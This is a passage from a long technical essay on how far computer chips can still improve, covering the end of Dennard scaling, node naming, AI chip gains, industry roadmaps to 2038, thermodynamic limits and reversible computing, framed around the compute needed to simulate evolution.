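| Cost per transistor, before about 2012 | Down 30% per generation | 13 years, with a new generation every two years |
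| Cost per transistor, since about 2012 | Flat or rising | No gain |
| Computation per watt, leading AI chips | About tenfold in a decade | 10 years |

The evolutionary argument depends on computation per dollar. A simulation can use as many chips as someone is willing to buy, so a chip with ten times the transistors at ten times the price brings it no closer. Energy use also matters, because electricity is part of the cost of computation. An Nvidia H100 running at its full 700 watts for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly a tenth of the chip's purchase price. If chips became a hundred times cheaper without using less energy, electricity would be the main expense, and further cuts in chip prices would hardly help.

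### Why shrinking a transistor used to improve everything

A transistor is an electrical switch. A short channel of silicon connects two of its terminals and conducts current when the voltage on a third terminal, the gate, rises above a threshold. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. Chips perform arithmetic by having transistors switch one another on and off, which takes energy because the gates and the wires attached to them have to be charged.

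This energy turns into heat. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) points out that if engineers kept adding transistors without reducing the heat from each, the chip would eventually melt. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published rules for avoiding this. If a transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink by the same factor, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

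One generation of shrinking multiplies a transistor's lengths and voltage by about 0.7. Its area falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of what it was, so twice as many transistors fit on the chip. Its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, falls only to 0.7, because the gate has half the area but the insulator is 0.7 times as thick. The energy used per switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.34. The transistor can also switch 1.4 times as often, so its power falls to 0.34 × 1.4, or about half. Twice as many transistors therefore use the same total power.

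| After one shrink, multiplied by | Voltage also falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Energy per switch | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Switches per second | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 |
| Power per square millimetre | 1 | 2 |

In the ideal case, twice as many transistors each work 1.4 times as fast, so the chip does 2.9 times as much computation on the same power. With a new generation every two years, computation per watt would rise tenfold in a little over four years, more than twice the rate Stanford HAI gives for recent AI chips. But if the voltage stays the same, the chip produces twice the heat.

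Chipmakers never followed the scaling rules exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 review by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues at Stanford, Intel and IBM, shows that processors stayed at 5 volts until the mid-1990s. Voltage then fell in proportion to feature size, to a little over 1 volt. Heat per square millimetre still rose thirtyfold, largely because designers doubled the clock speed each generation when the rules allowed only a factor of 1.4.

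### Why leakage ended Dennard scaling

Dennard's rules failed because a transistor never switches off completely. Some electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross the channel, and this leakage rises exponentially as the threshold voltage falls. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts multiplies the leakage by up to ten, so a shrink that lowers it from 300 to 210 millivolts can increase leakage about thirtyfold. Making the transistor smaller doesn't help, because the 60-millivolt figure depends on temperature rather than the transistor's size.

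For decades leakage was so small that engineers could ignore it. By the early 2000s it was using a noticeable share of a chip's power, and lowering the threshold voltage further would have wasted more energy than it saved. Horowitz and colleagues explain that chips are most efficient when leakage is about 30% of the power spent on useful switching. Because engineers could no longer lower the threshold, they could not lower the supply voltage much either without slowing the transistors down. From the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s onwards, supply voltage fell slowly or not at all.

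Current also leaked through the insulator under the gate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* notes that thinner insulators let more current through, and by then the layer was only a few atoms thick. In 2007 Intel began using a different material that gave the gate the same control with a thicker layer. This reduced the second leak but did not change the 60-millivolt limit.

The industry expected these problems. According to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, Dennard's 1974 paper mentioned the leakage limit, and a 1995 paper he co-wrote had a section on why the threshold voltage could not keep shrinking. Engineers could not predict whether someone would find a way around the limit, and in this case nobody did.

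### More cores and new transistor shapes

Clock speeds have stayed at a few billion steps per second since about 2005. Designers have used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Horowitz and colleagues explain that this saves energy because two units running at half speed do the same work as one at full speed, and slower circuits can use a lower voltage. If the voltage can fall by 30%, each operation takes about half the energy. The method works only when a program has enough tasks that can run at the same time.

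An evolutionary simulation can test thousands of creatures in parallel, but their generations have to run in sequence. At the billionfold speed-up that Shulman and Bostrom wanted, a program that updates each neuron once per simulated millisecond must finish each update in a trillionth of a second. A 3-gigahertz chip takes over 300 trillionths of a second for one clock cycle. Even at one update per cycle, a billion years of consecutive generations would take more than three centuries, however many chips ran in parallel. A designed search could use coarser time steps or far fewer generations, so this is mainly an obstacle to repeating evolution faithfully.

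Engineers also changed the shape of the transistor to reduce leakage. In older designs the gate lay flat on top of the channel and had little control over current that flowed deeper down. In 2011 Intel introduced the FinFET, in which the channel is a thin upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. The newest designs, called gate-all-around transistors, stack several thin sheets of silicon and surround each one with the gate. They are harder to make. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, manufacturers have to coat the underside of each sheet, where they have no direct line of sight, so they rely more on a process that deposits material one atomic layer at a time.

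Chipmakers also began joining several chips in one package, either side by side or stacked. AI processors in particular need memory very close to them, because they otherwise spend much of their time waiting for data. IEEE Spectrum reported that the densest published stacking method in 2020 had 12,000 connections per square millimetre. Stacking can make a computer faster and more efficient, but it doesn't make transistors cheaper, because chipmakers still have to manufacture every chip in the stack.

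### Why node names stopped measuring anything

Chipmakers name each process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, after a length. Until the mid-1990s, this was the actual length of the transistor's gate and also the half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one metal wire to the start of the next. With each new node, both measurements shrank to about 0.7 times their previous value, and so did the length in the name.

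Gate length and half-pitch then diverged. Manufacturers shrank gates faster than wires to gain speed, so the 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates. Leakage later stopped gates from shrinking, but the numbers in node names kept falling on the old schedule. Intel's 22-nanometre FinFETs had 26-nanometre gates and a 40-nanometre half-pitch. IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology* gives a gate length of 15 nanometres for the 7-nanometre node. By 2020, the engineers who write the industry's roadmap were complaining that "5-nanometre" chips would be 18-nanometre chips under the original definition (EDACafe, 2020).

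Node names exaggerate progress if taken literally. Going from 22 to 5 nanometres would mean about nineteen times the density, but the half-pitch shrank only from 40 to 18 nanometres. That allows about five times the density, plus whatever designers gained by arranging circuits more compactly. In TelecomTV's *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, Intel complained that some companies had moved to a new name with little or no increase in density. Intel had an interest in saying so, since its rivals were using smaller numbers in their node names.

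Process names also make the end of scaling look closer than it is. One nanometre is about the width of five silicon atoms, but nothing in a "1-nanometre" transistor has to be that small. Measured density is a better basis for estimating the growth rate in the gap formula, and computation per dollar is better still.

### Where AI chips got their speed

If the cost of a transistor has been flat since about 2012, computation per dollar can improve only if each transistor does more useful work. AI chips have achieved this by using numbers with fewer bits and circuits designed for one kind of calculation.

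Nvidia's published specifications make it possible to separate these gains from the effect of smaller transistors. The P100, released in 2016, has 15 billion transistors and performs about 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors and performs 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about six times as many. Five times as many transistors and a slightly faster clock explain nearly all of this increase.

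But the H100 also has special circuits for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which is most of the work in running a neural network. With 16-bit numbers, these circuits perform 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, fifteen times the chip's standard 32-bit rate. Both rates are for the same chip, so smaller transistors can't explain the difference. Shortening the numbers from 19 bits to 16 doubles the speed. The remaining factor of about seven comes from the matrix circuits and from shortening the numbers from 32 bits to 19.

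The H100 also uses 700 watts, compared with 300 for the P100. Over six years, performance per watt improved only 2.7-fold for standard arithmetic but about twentyfold for 16-bit arithmetic, which is faster than Stanford HAI's average for leading chips. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in a 2023 talk that the speed of running AI models on one chip had increased a thousandfold in about ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to shorter numbers, 12.5 to more specialised instructions, 2 to skipping zeros and only 2.5 to better manufacturing.

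Both main sources of improvement can run out, as the gains Moore attributed to cleverness did in 1975. The H100 can already process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Three more halvings would reach a single bit, so if each halving doubles the speed, shorter numbers can make chips at most eight times faster, a gain of 0.9 orders of magnitude. Many calculations would become too inaccurate well before numbers got that short.

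Specialised circuits save energy by removing the work around a calculation, such as fetching and decoding instructions. If arithmetic takes a tenth of the energy in a general-purpose processor, removing everything else can improve efficiency at most tenfold.

An evolutionary simulation might not benefit fully from these gains. Matrix circuits are fastest when many inputs pass through the same network, but every creature in an evolving population has a different brain. This is why Sarkar and colleagues built their random changes out of small matrices. Detailed neuron models may also need numbers with more bits than language models do. The advertised speeds of AI chips therefore overstate how fast the chips would run such a simulation.

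### The rising research effort behind each doubling

Even the steady growth in transistor counts took more and more research. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the two-year doubling took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, which means the research effort doubled about once a decade. They estimated the number of researchers from research spending, adjusted for wages. If the same trend held, keeping up Moore's law after another century would take more than 800 times as much research as it does now.

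More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. SemiAnalysis' *Interconnects Beyond Copper*, a report on a December 2025 chip conference, describes "massive research efforts" that bring small gains, but adds that the industry has a long record of proving pessimists wrong.

Thorstad uses Bloom's result to argue against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI systems able to improve themselves will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Research on chips, drugs and farming has followed this pattern, and he sees no reason why AI research should be an exception. He accepts that AI researchers might avoid part of the difficulty, since one reason research gets harder is that people need longer to learn what others have already discovered, and machines are good at storing knowledge. But he argues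 that the best ideas run out because of the nature of the research problem, whoever is working on it.

Thorstad also applies the result to a model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which the rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposed that a system's capacity doubles every eighteen months under constant effort, roughly as hardware and software had. In that case recalcitrance falls as capacity rises, and a system that adds its growing capacity to the effort improves explosively. Thorstad objects that the effort spent on improving chips rose eighteenfold. He concludes that chips became harder to improve and that Bostrom's model would not even give exponential growth.

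The arithmetic does not support that conclusion for hardware. Between 1971 and 2014, capacity doubled every two years, growing by a factor of about three million, while research effort grew by a factor of 18. Each doubling took more work, but a doubling in 2014 also added far more capacity than one in 1971. Recalcitrance, which in Bostrom's formula is the effort needed per unit of added capacity, therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If research effort then grew in proportion to capacity, as he assumes for a self-improving system, the formula would still give faster-than-exponential growth.

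Thorstad has better objections to the model. One is that building factories and mining materials take time however clever the researchers are, and a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, citing a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains at chess, Go and weather prediction. This second objection matters less here, because the compute gap is a shortage of computation, and closing it does not require intelligence to improve as fast as hardware does.

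## How far chips can still improve

Chip manufacturers and research institutes, which publish plans reaching more than ten years ahead, expect logic circuits to keep shrinking until about 2040, but at less than half the historical pace. Physics also limits how much computation a conventional chip can do with a joule of energy, and today's chips are probably about a factor of 100 below that limit.

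### The roadmap to 2038

The Belgian research institute imec develops manufacturing methods with most of the large chip companies and regularly updates a roadmap for the industry. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) reports that imec expects the 0.3-nanometre class, called A3, by 2038. The A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so A14 is the 1.4-nanometre class and A7 the 0.7-nanometre class.

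Designers assemble logic chips from standard cells, small blocks of transistors that each perform one simple operation. A cell's width depends on the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. According to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), imec expects the gate pitch to shrink from 48 nanometres at N2, the newest generation in mass production, to 39 nanometres at A3. It expects cell height to shrink much more, from 132 nanometres to 50. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) notes that the gate pitch reaches fundamental limits after the A10 generation, around 2030, so later gains must come mainly from reducing cell height.

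The main way to make cells shorter is to stack transistors. Logic circuits pair two types of transistor, one that conducts when its gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. Chipmakers now place the two side by side, but a complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts one on top of the other. In Intel's experiments, this shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50%.

No one has mass-produced CFETs yet, and imec has repeatedly changed its forecast of when someone will. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* describes an earlier imec roadmap that put their arrival in 2028, and its *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* describes another that put it around 2032. In September 2026, imec wrote in *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* that it expected them "most likely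 from A7 onwards", which then meant about 2033. Two months later, imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, put commercial use at 2036, according to *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 快科技.

Laboratory results show why stacked transistors are taking so long. To reach the lower transistor of each pair, imec makes electrical contacts from the back of the silicon wafer. In one year of research, an improved method raised the share of lower transistors that survive manufacturing from 45% to 85%. Even at 85%, a cell with only two such transistors would fail more than a quarter of the time, and a processor needs billions of them to work. Samsung's latest stacked transistors have a gate pitch of 42 nanometres, according to the VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026), so the dimensions are already about right. Chen's *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with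 3D nanostack transistor platform* (2026) reports that IBM has also shown a stacked design, which the company says allows at least a decade of further scaling. A3 would need more than stacking, and imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs for adoption in the logic technology* lists a gate that wraps further around the channel and a different crystal orientation for each type of transistor.

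TSMC's schedule covers a shorter period and is more dependable, because customers are already designing chips for it. The company plans trial production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*. A13 and A12 should follow in 2029, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews (2026), in *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場*. TSMC promises in *An Innovation Pioneer* that A14 will either run up to 15% faster than N2 at the same power or use up to 30% less power at the same speed, and will fit over 20% more logic in the same area. Compared with N2P, an improved version of N2, A14 offers either 14% higher performance or 23% lower power use, according to Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*.

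### Memory cells start shrinking again

Processors also contain a lot of SRAM, the fast memory that holds the numbers a chip is working on. SRAM usually uses six transistors to store each bit. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* reports that TSMC calculates "chip density" for a mixture of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. If logic becomes 1.2 times as dense and the other half doesn't shrink, the whole chip becomes only 1.09 times as dense.

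Memory cells have been hard to shrink. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki gives the area of TSMC's densest memory cell as 0.021 square micrometres in both the N5 process, which entered production in 2020, and the main version of N3. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* gives the same figure for N2 and reports a target below 0.017 for A14, a reduction of about 19%.

The two sources disagree about N2's cell size. The SemiWiki post says that N2 had already cut the cell to about 0.0175, which would leave a reduction of only 3% for A14. It also says that N2 fits 38 megabits into a square millimetre. At the old cell size, 38 million cells would fill about 80% of that area and leave the rest for control circuits, so N2 could have reached this density by shrinking the control circuits instead of the cells. Either way, the cell shrinks by about a fifth from 2020 to 2028, whereas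 halving every two years would have made it sixteen times smaller.

Simulating many brains takes a lot of memory because the computer must store the strength of every synapse. At 16 bits each, the 7,500 synapses of one nematode take up 0.003 square millimetres of N2's memory. The 10^21 nematodes in Cotra's estimate would need about three million square kilometres of it, roughly the area of India. Programmers would keep most of the synapse data in slower, denser memory and move it in and out, which takes time and energy.

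For AI chips, imec hopes to move much of the memory into the interposer, the layer of silicon underneath the processor. On its roadmap, memory density there rises from 40 megabits per square millimetre at N2 to 300 at A2, around 2041.

### The plans in orders of magnitude

The product of gate pitch and cell height falls from 6,336 square nanometres at N2 to 1,950 at A3. Logic would therefore become 3.2 times as dense, a gain of half an order of magnitude, between 2025, when N2 entered production, and 2038.

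Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* reports that TSMC expects its A14 generation of chips to be 4.2 times as energy-efficient as N7, from 2018, and that each major generation uses about 30% less power than the last. At that rate, five more generations after N2 (A14, A10, A7, A5 and A3) would cut the energy per operation to about a sixth of N2's.

| From 2025 to 2038 | Improvement | Orders of magnitude | Time for a tenfold gain |
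|---|---|---|---|
| Logic density, imec's plan | 3.2 times | 0.5 | 25 years |
| Energy efficiency, at TSMC's rate | 6 times | 0.8 | 17 years |
| Doubling every two years | 90 times | 2.0 | 6.6 years |

These figures leave out improvements in chip design. Stanford HAI's estimate of a tenfold gain in computation per watt over a decade includes them, and comparing it with TSMC's factor of 4.2 suggests that better design and shorter number formats more than doubled the gain. The figures also assume no delays. Different editions of imec's roadmap have put A2, the generation after A3, at 2036 (according to Bits&Chips), 2039, 2041 and 2043 (according to Wccftech). If A3 arrives two years late, density will take 29 years to rise tenfold.

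### How earlier forecasts of the end fared

People have been predicting the end of Moore's law for over fifty years, so the current slowdown may be another false alarm. In 1972, Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead's *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics* calculated how small a transistor could be before its insulator broke down, and estimated that chips might eventually hold 10^7 to 10^8 transistors per square centimetre. Huawei's latest phone processor, which stacks parts of its circuitry, has 2.4 × 10^10, which is 240 times the upper estimate.

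In 1999 Intel's Paul Packan warned in *Pushing the Limits* that transistors were approaching several fundamental limits and that there were "no known solutions". One of his worries was current leaking through the insulator under the gate, a problem Intel solved in 2007.

The industry's last International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, dated 2015 and published in 2016, forecast that the length of a transistor's gate would shrink to 10 nanometres by 2021 and then stay there, because further shrinking would no longer be economical. Chipmakers would build upwards instead. Some of the press took this to mean that transistors would stop shrinking in 2021.

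Transistors are still shrinking, since gate pitch and cell height are both falling. But the gates themselves have nearly stopped shrinking, and earlier than the 2015 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors projected. It forecast that gate length would level off at 10 nanometres, but by 2022 its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, put the figure at 12. The 2015 roadmap was also too optimistic about when stacking layers of transistors would take over from shrinking them. It forecast that chipmakers would start stacking in the 2020s, and imec now expects this in 2036.

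Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said for years that Moore's law is dead. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive until* cites an imec roadmap to dispute this and calls the law "very much alive and kicking". Huang sells expensive chips and has a reason to tell customers not to expect cheaper ones, while imec makes its money from research into further scaling. Both can be right, because Huang is talking about price and imec's roadmap only counts new generations of chips.

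This record is a good reason to doubt predictions of the year progress will stop. It gives much less support to the idea that progress will return to its old speed, because engineers got around the insulator problem but not the thermal leakage that ended Dennard scaling.

### How short a gate can be

A transistor is off when its gate raises an energy barrier in the channel. Thermal leakage comes from electrons that get over this barrier. In a very short channel, others pass straight through it, a quantum effect called tunnelling. The chance of this falls exponentially with the length of the barrier:

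**tunnelling probability ≈ exp(−2L√(2mφ) / ħ)**

Here L is the length of the barrier, φ its height, m the effective mass of an electron in the material and ħ the reduced Planck constant. With typical values for silicon (a barrier height of 0.3 electronvolts and an effective mass 0.19 times that of a free electron), shortening the barrier by one nanometre makes tunnelling about eleven times as likely. When the barrier is roughly 5 nanometres long, as many electrons go through it as over it. Below that length, the transistor leaks badly however well the gate controls the channel.

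Real gates stop shrinking well before 5 nanometres because a shorter gate would lose control of the channel. The gate pitch also has to fit a metal contact and an insulating spacer on each side of the gate, and these can't shrink much either, so imec's gate pitch levels off at around 40 nanometres even though the gate takes up less than a third of it.

Thinner channels would help, since a gate controls a thin layer better than a thick one. Some materials form sheets only a few atoms thick, and in some of these, electrons behave as if they were heavier, so they tunnel less. In 2016 a team at Berkeley led by Ali Javey used one such material, molybdenum disulphide, to make a single working laboratory transistor with a gate one nanometre long. According to *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling* (James, 2026), imec, ASML and TSMC have now made transistors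 from such materials on a full-size wafer with ordinary production equipment, and 94% of them worked. Their gates were 28 nanometres long, so for now they are larger than the silicon transistors they might replace.

### Heat and wires

An H100 produces 700 watts of heat from about eight square centimetres of silicon. That is 86 watts per square centimetre, more than ten times the figure for a kitchen hotplate. Luc Van den hove, Vandenameele's predecessor at imec, listed this "power wall" among the main obstacles to further scaling, because it is getting harder to bring power into a chip and to take the heat out.

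A14 alone should not make cooling harder. It fits 1.2 times as much logic into each square millimetre, but each circuit uses 27% less power, so the heat per square millimetre falls by about 12% at the same clock speed. Stacking is more difficult, because ten layers that each produce as much heat as an H100 would give off 860 watts per square centimetre. That is slightly more than the 790 watts per square centimetre that David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease removed in 1981 by pumping water through tiny channels in the silicon. Cooling ten layers therefore isn't out of reach, but it would leave no room for more layers with their method.

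The energy used by each operation matters more for the compute gap than the limit heat puts on how much computing fits into one place, because anyone with enough land and money can spread the chips out. Much of that energy goes into wires. A chip sends a bit by charging or discharging a wire, and charging it takes energy equal to the wire's capacitance times the voltage squared. A millimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads however thin it is, so charging it at 0.7 volts takes about 0.1 picojoules. If the bits are random, a wire has to be charged in a quarter of the cycles on average, so moving two 16-bit numbers by one millimetre takes about 0.8 picojoules. An H100 uses 0.7 picojoules in total for a 16-bit FLOP, which is possible only because its matrix circuits use each number many times before fetching another.

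Smaller transistors save energy by bringing circuits closer together, which shortens the wires between them, but they don't reduce the energy used per millimetre of wire. Thinner wires also have more resistance. According to Cadence, a chip design software company, copper wires need a barrier layer that can't get thinner along with the wire. If the barrier is 2 nanometres thick on each side, N2's narrowest wires, which are about 11 nanometres wide, have 7 nanometres left for copper. A3's would be 6 to 8 nanometres wide, leaving only 2 to 4. Ruthenium conducts less well than copper but doesn't need the barrier, so it can be the better choice at these widths.

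### The Landauer limit

Erdil's estimate of evolution's computation started from the Landauer limit, which Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived in 1961. Before an erasure, a bit might be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 in either case, so the memory has half as many possible states as before. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings must take up the difference as heat. The least energy this takes is:

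**E = kT ln 2**

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin this gives 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues confirmed the principle by moving a tiny glass bead between two light traps. The heat approached Landauer's value as they moved the bead more slowly.

Refrigerating the computer doesn't avoid the limit. At 3 kelvin each erasure takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300 kelvin, but a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to 300, so the total energy is the same. A computer in deep space could release its heat directly to its surroundings, if it had enough surface to radiate from.

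An H100 uses 7 × 10^-13 joules for a 16-bit FLOP, about 250 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. The room for improvement is smaller than this ratio, because a FLOP involves far more than one erasure. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information. A 16-bit floating-point multiplication requires multiplying two 11-bit numbers. By the schoolbook method, this takes 121 AND gates to produce the partial products and about a hundred adders, of around five gates each, to sum them. Adding the exponents and shifting the result into place takes more. A conventional design uses roughly 1,000 gates in total, each of which overwrites its previous output.

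Each erasure must also be reliable. At energies near the Landauer limit, the random jostling of atoms would constantly flip bits. The chance of an accidental flip falls roughly as exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy used per operation. A chip with 10^11 switches, each working a billion times a second, performs about 3 × 10^27 operations in a year. Keeping the expected number of errors below one over that year takes about 63 kT per operation, or about 90 times the Landauer limit. Error correction could lower this, though the extra circuits need energy too.

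With 1,000 gates and a factor of 90, a FLOP takes 2.6 × 10^-16 joules, which is 3.4 orders of magnitude less than on the H100. This figure still doesn't include the energy used by the wires.

### What is left for conventional chips

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how efficient chips could become with CMOS, the standard technology that pairs two types of transistor. They divided a chip's energy use into switching transistors, charging the wires between them, and leakage. For each part, they estimated the minimum energy per FLOP using Landauer's principle, published estimates of the physical quantities, and data from existing chips. Their central estimate for the best possible chip was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the processors available at the time.

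The size of a multiplication circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation should take about sixteen times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On that basis, the limit is 3 × 10^14 16-bit FLOP per joule. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10^12, which is again about 200 times below the limit.

| Energy for one 16-bit FLOP | Joules | Orders of magnitude below the H100 |
|---|---|---|
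| Nvidia H100 | 7 × 10^-13 | 0 |
| Limit from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu | 3 × 10^-15 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 reliable bit erasures, no wires | 2.6 × 10^-16 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 erasures at the Landauer limit | 2.9 × 10^-18 | 5.4 |
| One erasure at the Landauer limit | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 8.4 |

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the remaining gain at 50 to 1,000 times, or 1.7 to 3 orders of magnitude. The length of wire that each operation needs depends on how cleverly people design the chip, which is hard to predict from physics. A multiplier with far fewer gates, or a layout with much shorter wires, could push the gain above the central estimate.

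Chips have moved slightly closer to this limit since 2023. Nvidia's B200 performs 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s on 1,000 watts, making it 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, so efficiency can still improve by a factor of about 130. If efficiency keeps rising tenfold a decade, as Stanford HAI found it did over the past ten years, conventional chips will reach the limit in the mid-2040s. If gains come only from better manufacturing, they will reach it around 2060.

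A limit on efficiency also limits price-performance, because electricity costs money. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules, enough for a chip at the limit to perform 10^22 FLOP. An H100 running at full capacity for five years performs about 5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar spent on the chip and its electricity. So even if chips became free, computation per dollar could rise by only about 3.3 orders of magnitude without cheaper electricity or a different kind of computer. A century of progress at the rate Shulman and Bostrom used would require a rise of fifteen orders of magnitude.

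### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything except, eventually, the answer. It keeps a record of every step, copies the answer, and then runs the whole calculation backwards, which returns the record to its blank state. Each step has to be reversible, so the computer needs gates whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and outputs three. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1, so applying it twice restores the original bits.

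Reversible logic saves nothing if the circuits still waste energy in the usual way. An ordinary chip connects each wire abruptly to the power supply, and half of the energy it draws turns into heat in the resistance of the circuit. If the voltage rises gradually instead, less energy is lost:

**energy lost ≈ (RC / t) × CV²**

Here R is the resistance, C the capacitance, V the voltage and t the time taken to charge the wire. Charging the wire abruptly loses ½CV², so charging it gradually over a time of 200RC loses a hundredth as much. The circuit also has to recover the stored energy when it discharges the wire, usually with a resonator that passes energy to and from the wire.

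Reversible circuits save energy by running more slowly. Cutting the energy lost per operation to a hundredth makes each operation take very roughly a hundred times as long, so the builder needs a hundred times as many circuits for the same rate of computation. This isn't worthwhile at today's prices, because five years of electricity adds only about a tenth to the price of an H100. Reversible computing becomes attractive once hardware is so cheap that electricity is nearly the whole cost, or where the problem is removing heat. Transistors also leak current all the time, so slower operations lose more energy to leakage, and beyond some point slowing down further increases total energy use.

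A computer that simply runs forwards and then backwards also needs space to record every step, so a calculation of 1,024 steps needs space for 1,024 entries. Bennett later found a method that erases and recomputes parts of the record along the way. It needs space for only 11 saved states, but takes 58 times as many steps.

Evolutionary search suits reversible computing fairly well. After testing a creature, the search only has to keep its score, perhaps a few dozen bits. A reversible computer could simulate the creature's life, copy the score and then run the simulation backwards. Almost all the computation is in the testing, so almost all of it could in principle avoid Landauer's limit.

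Existing machines are far from this. In the late 1990s researchers at MIT built Pendulum, a small reversible processor. In 2020 Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University built MANA, a 4-bit superconducting processor that switches gradually at 4.2 kelvin, though its logic isn't fully reversible. They estimated that the technology uses about an eightieth of the energy of a 7-nanometre chip, even counting refrigeration. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing made a silicon test chip that recovered part of the energy from its circuits. Vaire aims to improve efficiency 4,000-fold (3.6 orders of magnitude) over ten to fifteen years, which would be well past the estimated limit for conventional chips. The test chip is weak evidence that Vaire will reach that goal, and nobody has built a reversible processor that could compete with an AI chip on any practical task.

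### Light and quantum computers

Optical processors can multiply a list of numbers by a matrix as light passes through them. The multiplication takes very little energy, but converting the numbers into light and back also uses energy. The number of conversions grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of neurons, so the method works best on large, densely connected networks.

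Nematodes are poorly suited to this kind of processor. Updating a worm's 302 neurons takes 604 conversions, and only about 7,500 of the 91,000 possible connections exist. If each conversion takes a picojoule, each useful multiplication takes 0.08 picojoules, compared with 1.4 for a multiplication and an addition on an H100. That is a seventeenfold gain, but every worm has different connections, so the processor would have to reset its matrix for each one, which can easily take more energy than the multiplication saves. The processor works better if one brain runs for a long time on its own hardware.

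Quantum computers are sometimes proposed as a way around the problem, because Grover's algorithm searches N possibilities in roughly √N steps. It would need about 80,000 tests to find one good design among 10^10, but each test would have to run as a quantum computation, and the tests would have to run one after another. If each test covered twenty years of a creature's life in real time, the search would take 1.6 million years. Dividing the work among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster, whereas a million ordinary computers would make an ordinary search a million times faster. Grover's algorithm is also meant for problems in which partial solutions don't help guide the search, and the evolutionary argument assumes that intelligence isn't one of them. No one has found a quantum method that beats a conventional chip at simulating neurons, which on the usual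 view work by ordinary chemistry and electricity.

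## How much computing exists and why it grows faster than chips improve

The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its computing capacity is equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, that is 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This is 150,000 times, or 5.2 orders of magnitude, faster than the K computer, which Shulman and Bostrom used for comparison in 2012. At the rate of progress they assumed, the increase over those fourteen years would have been only 2.1 orders of magnitude.

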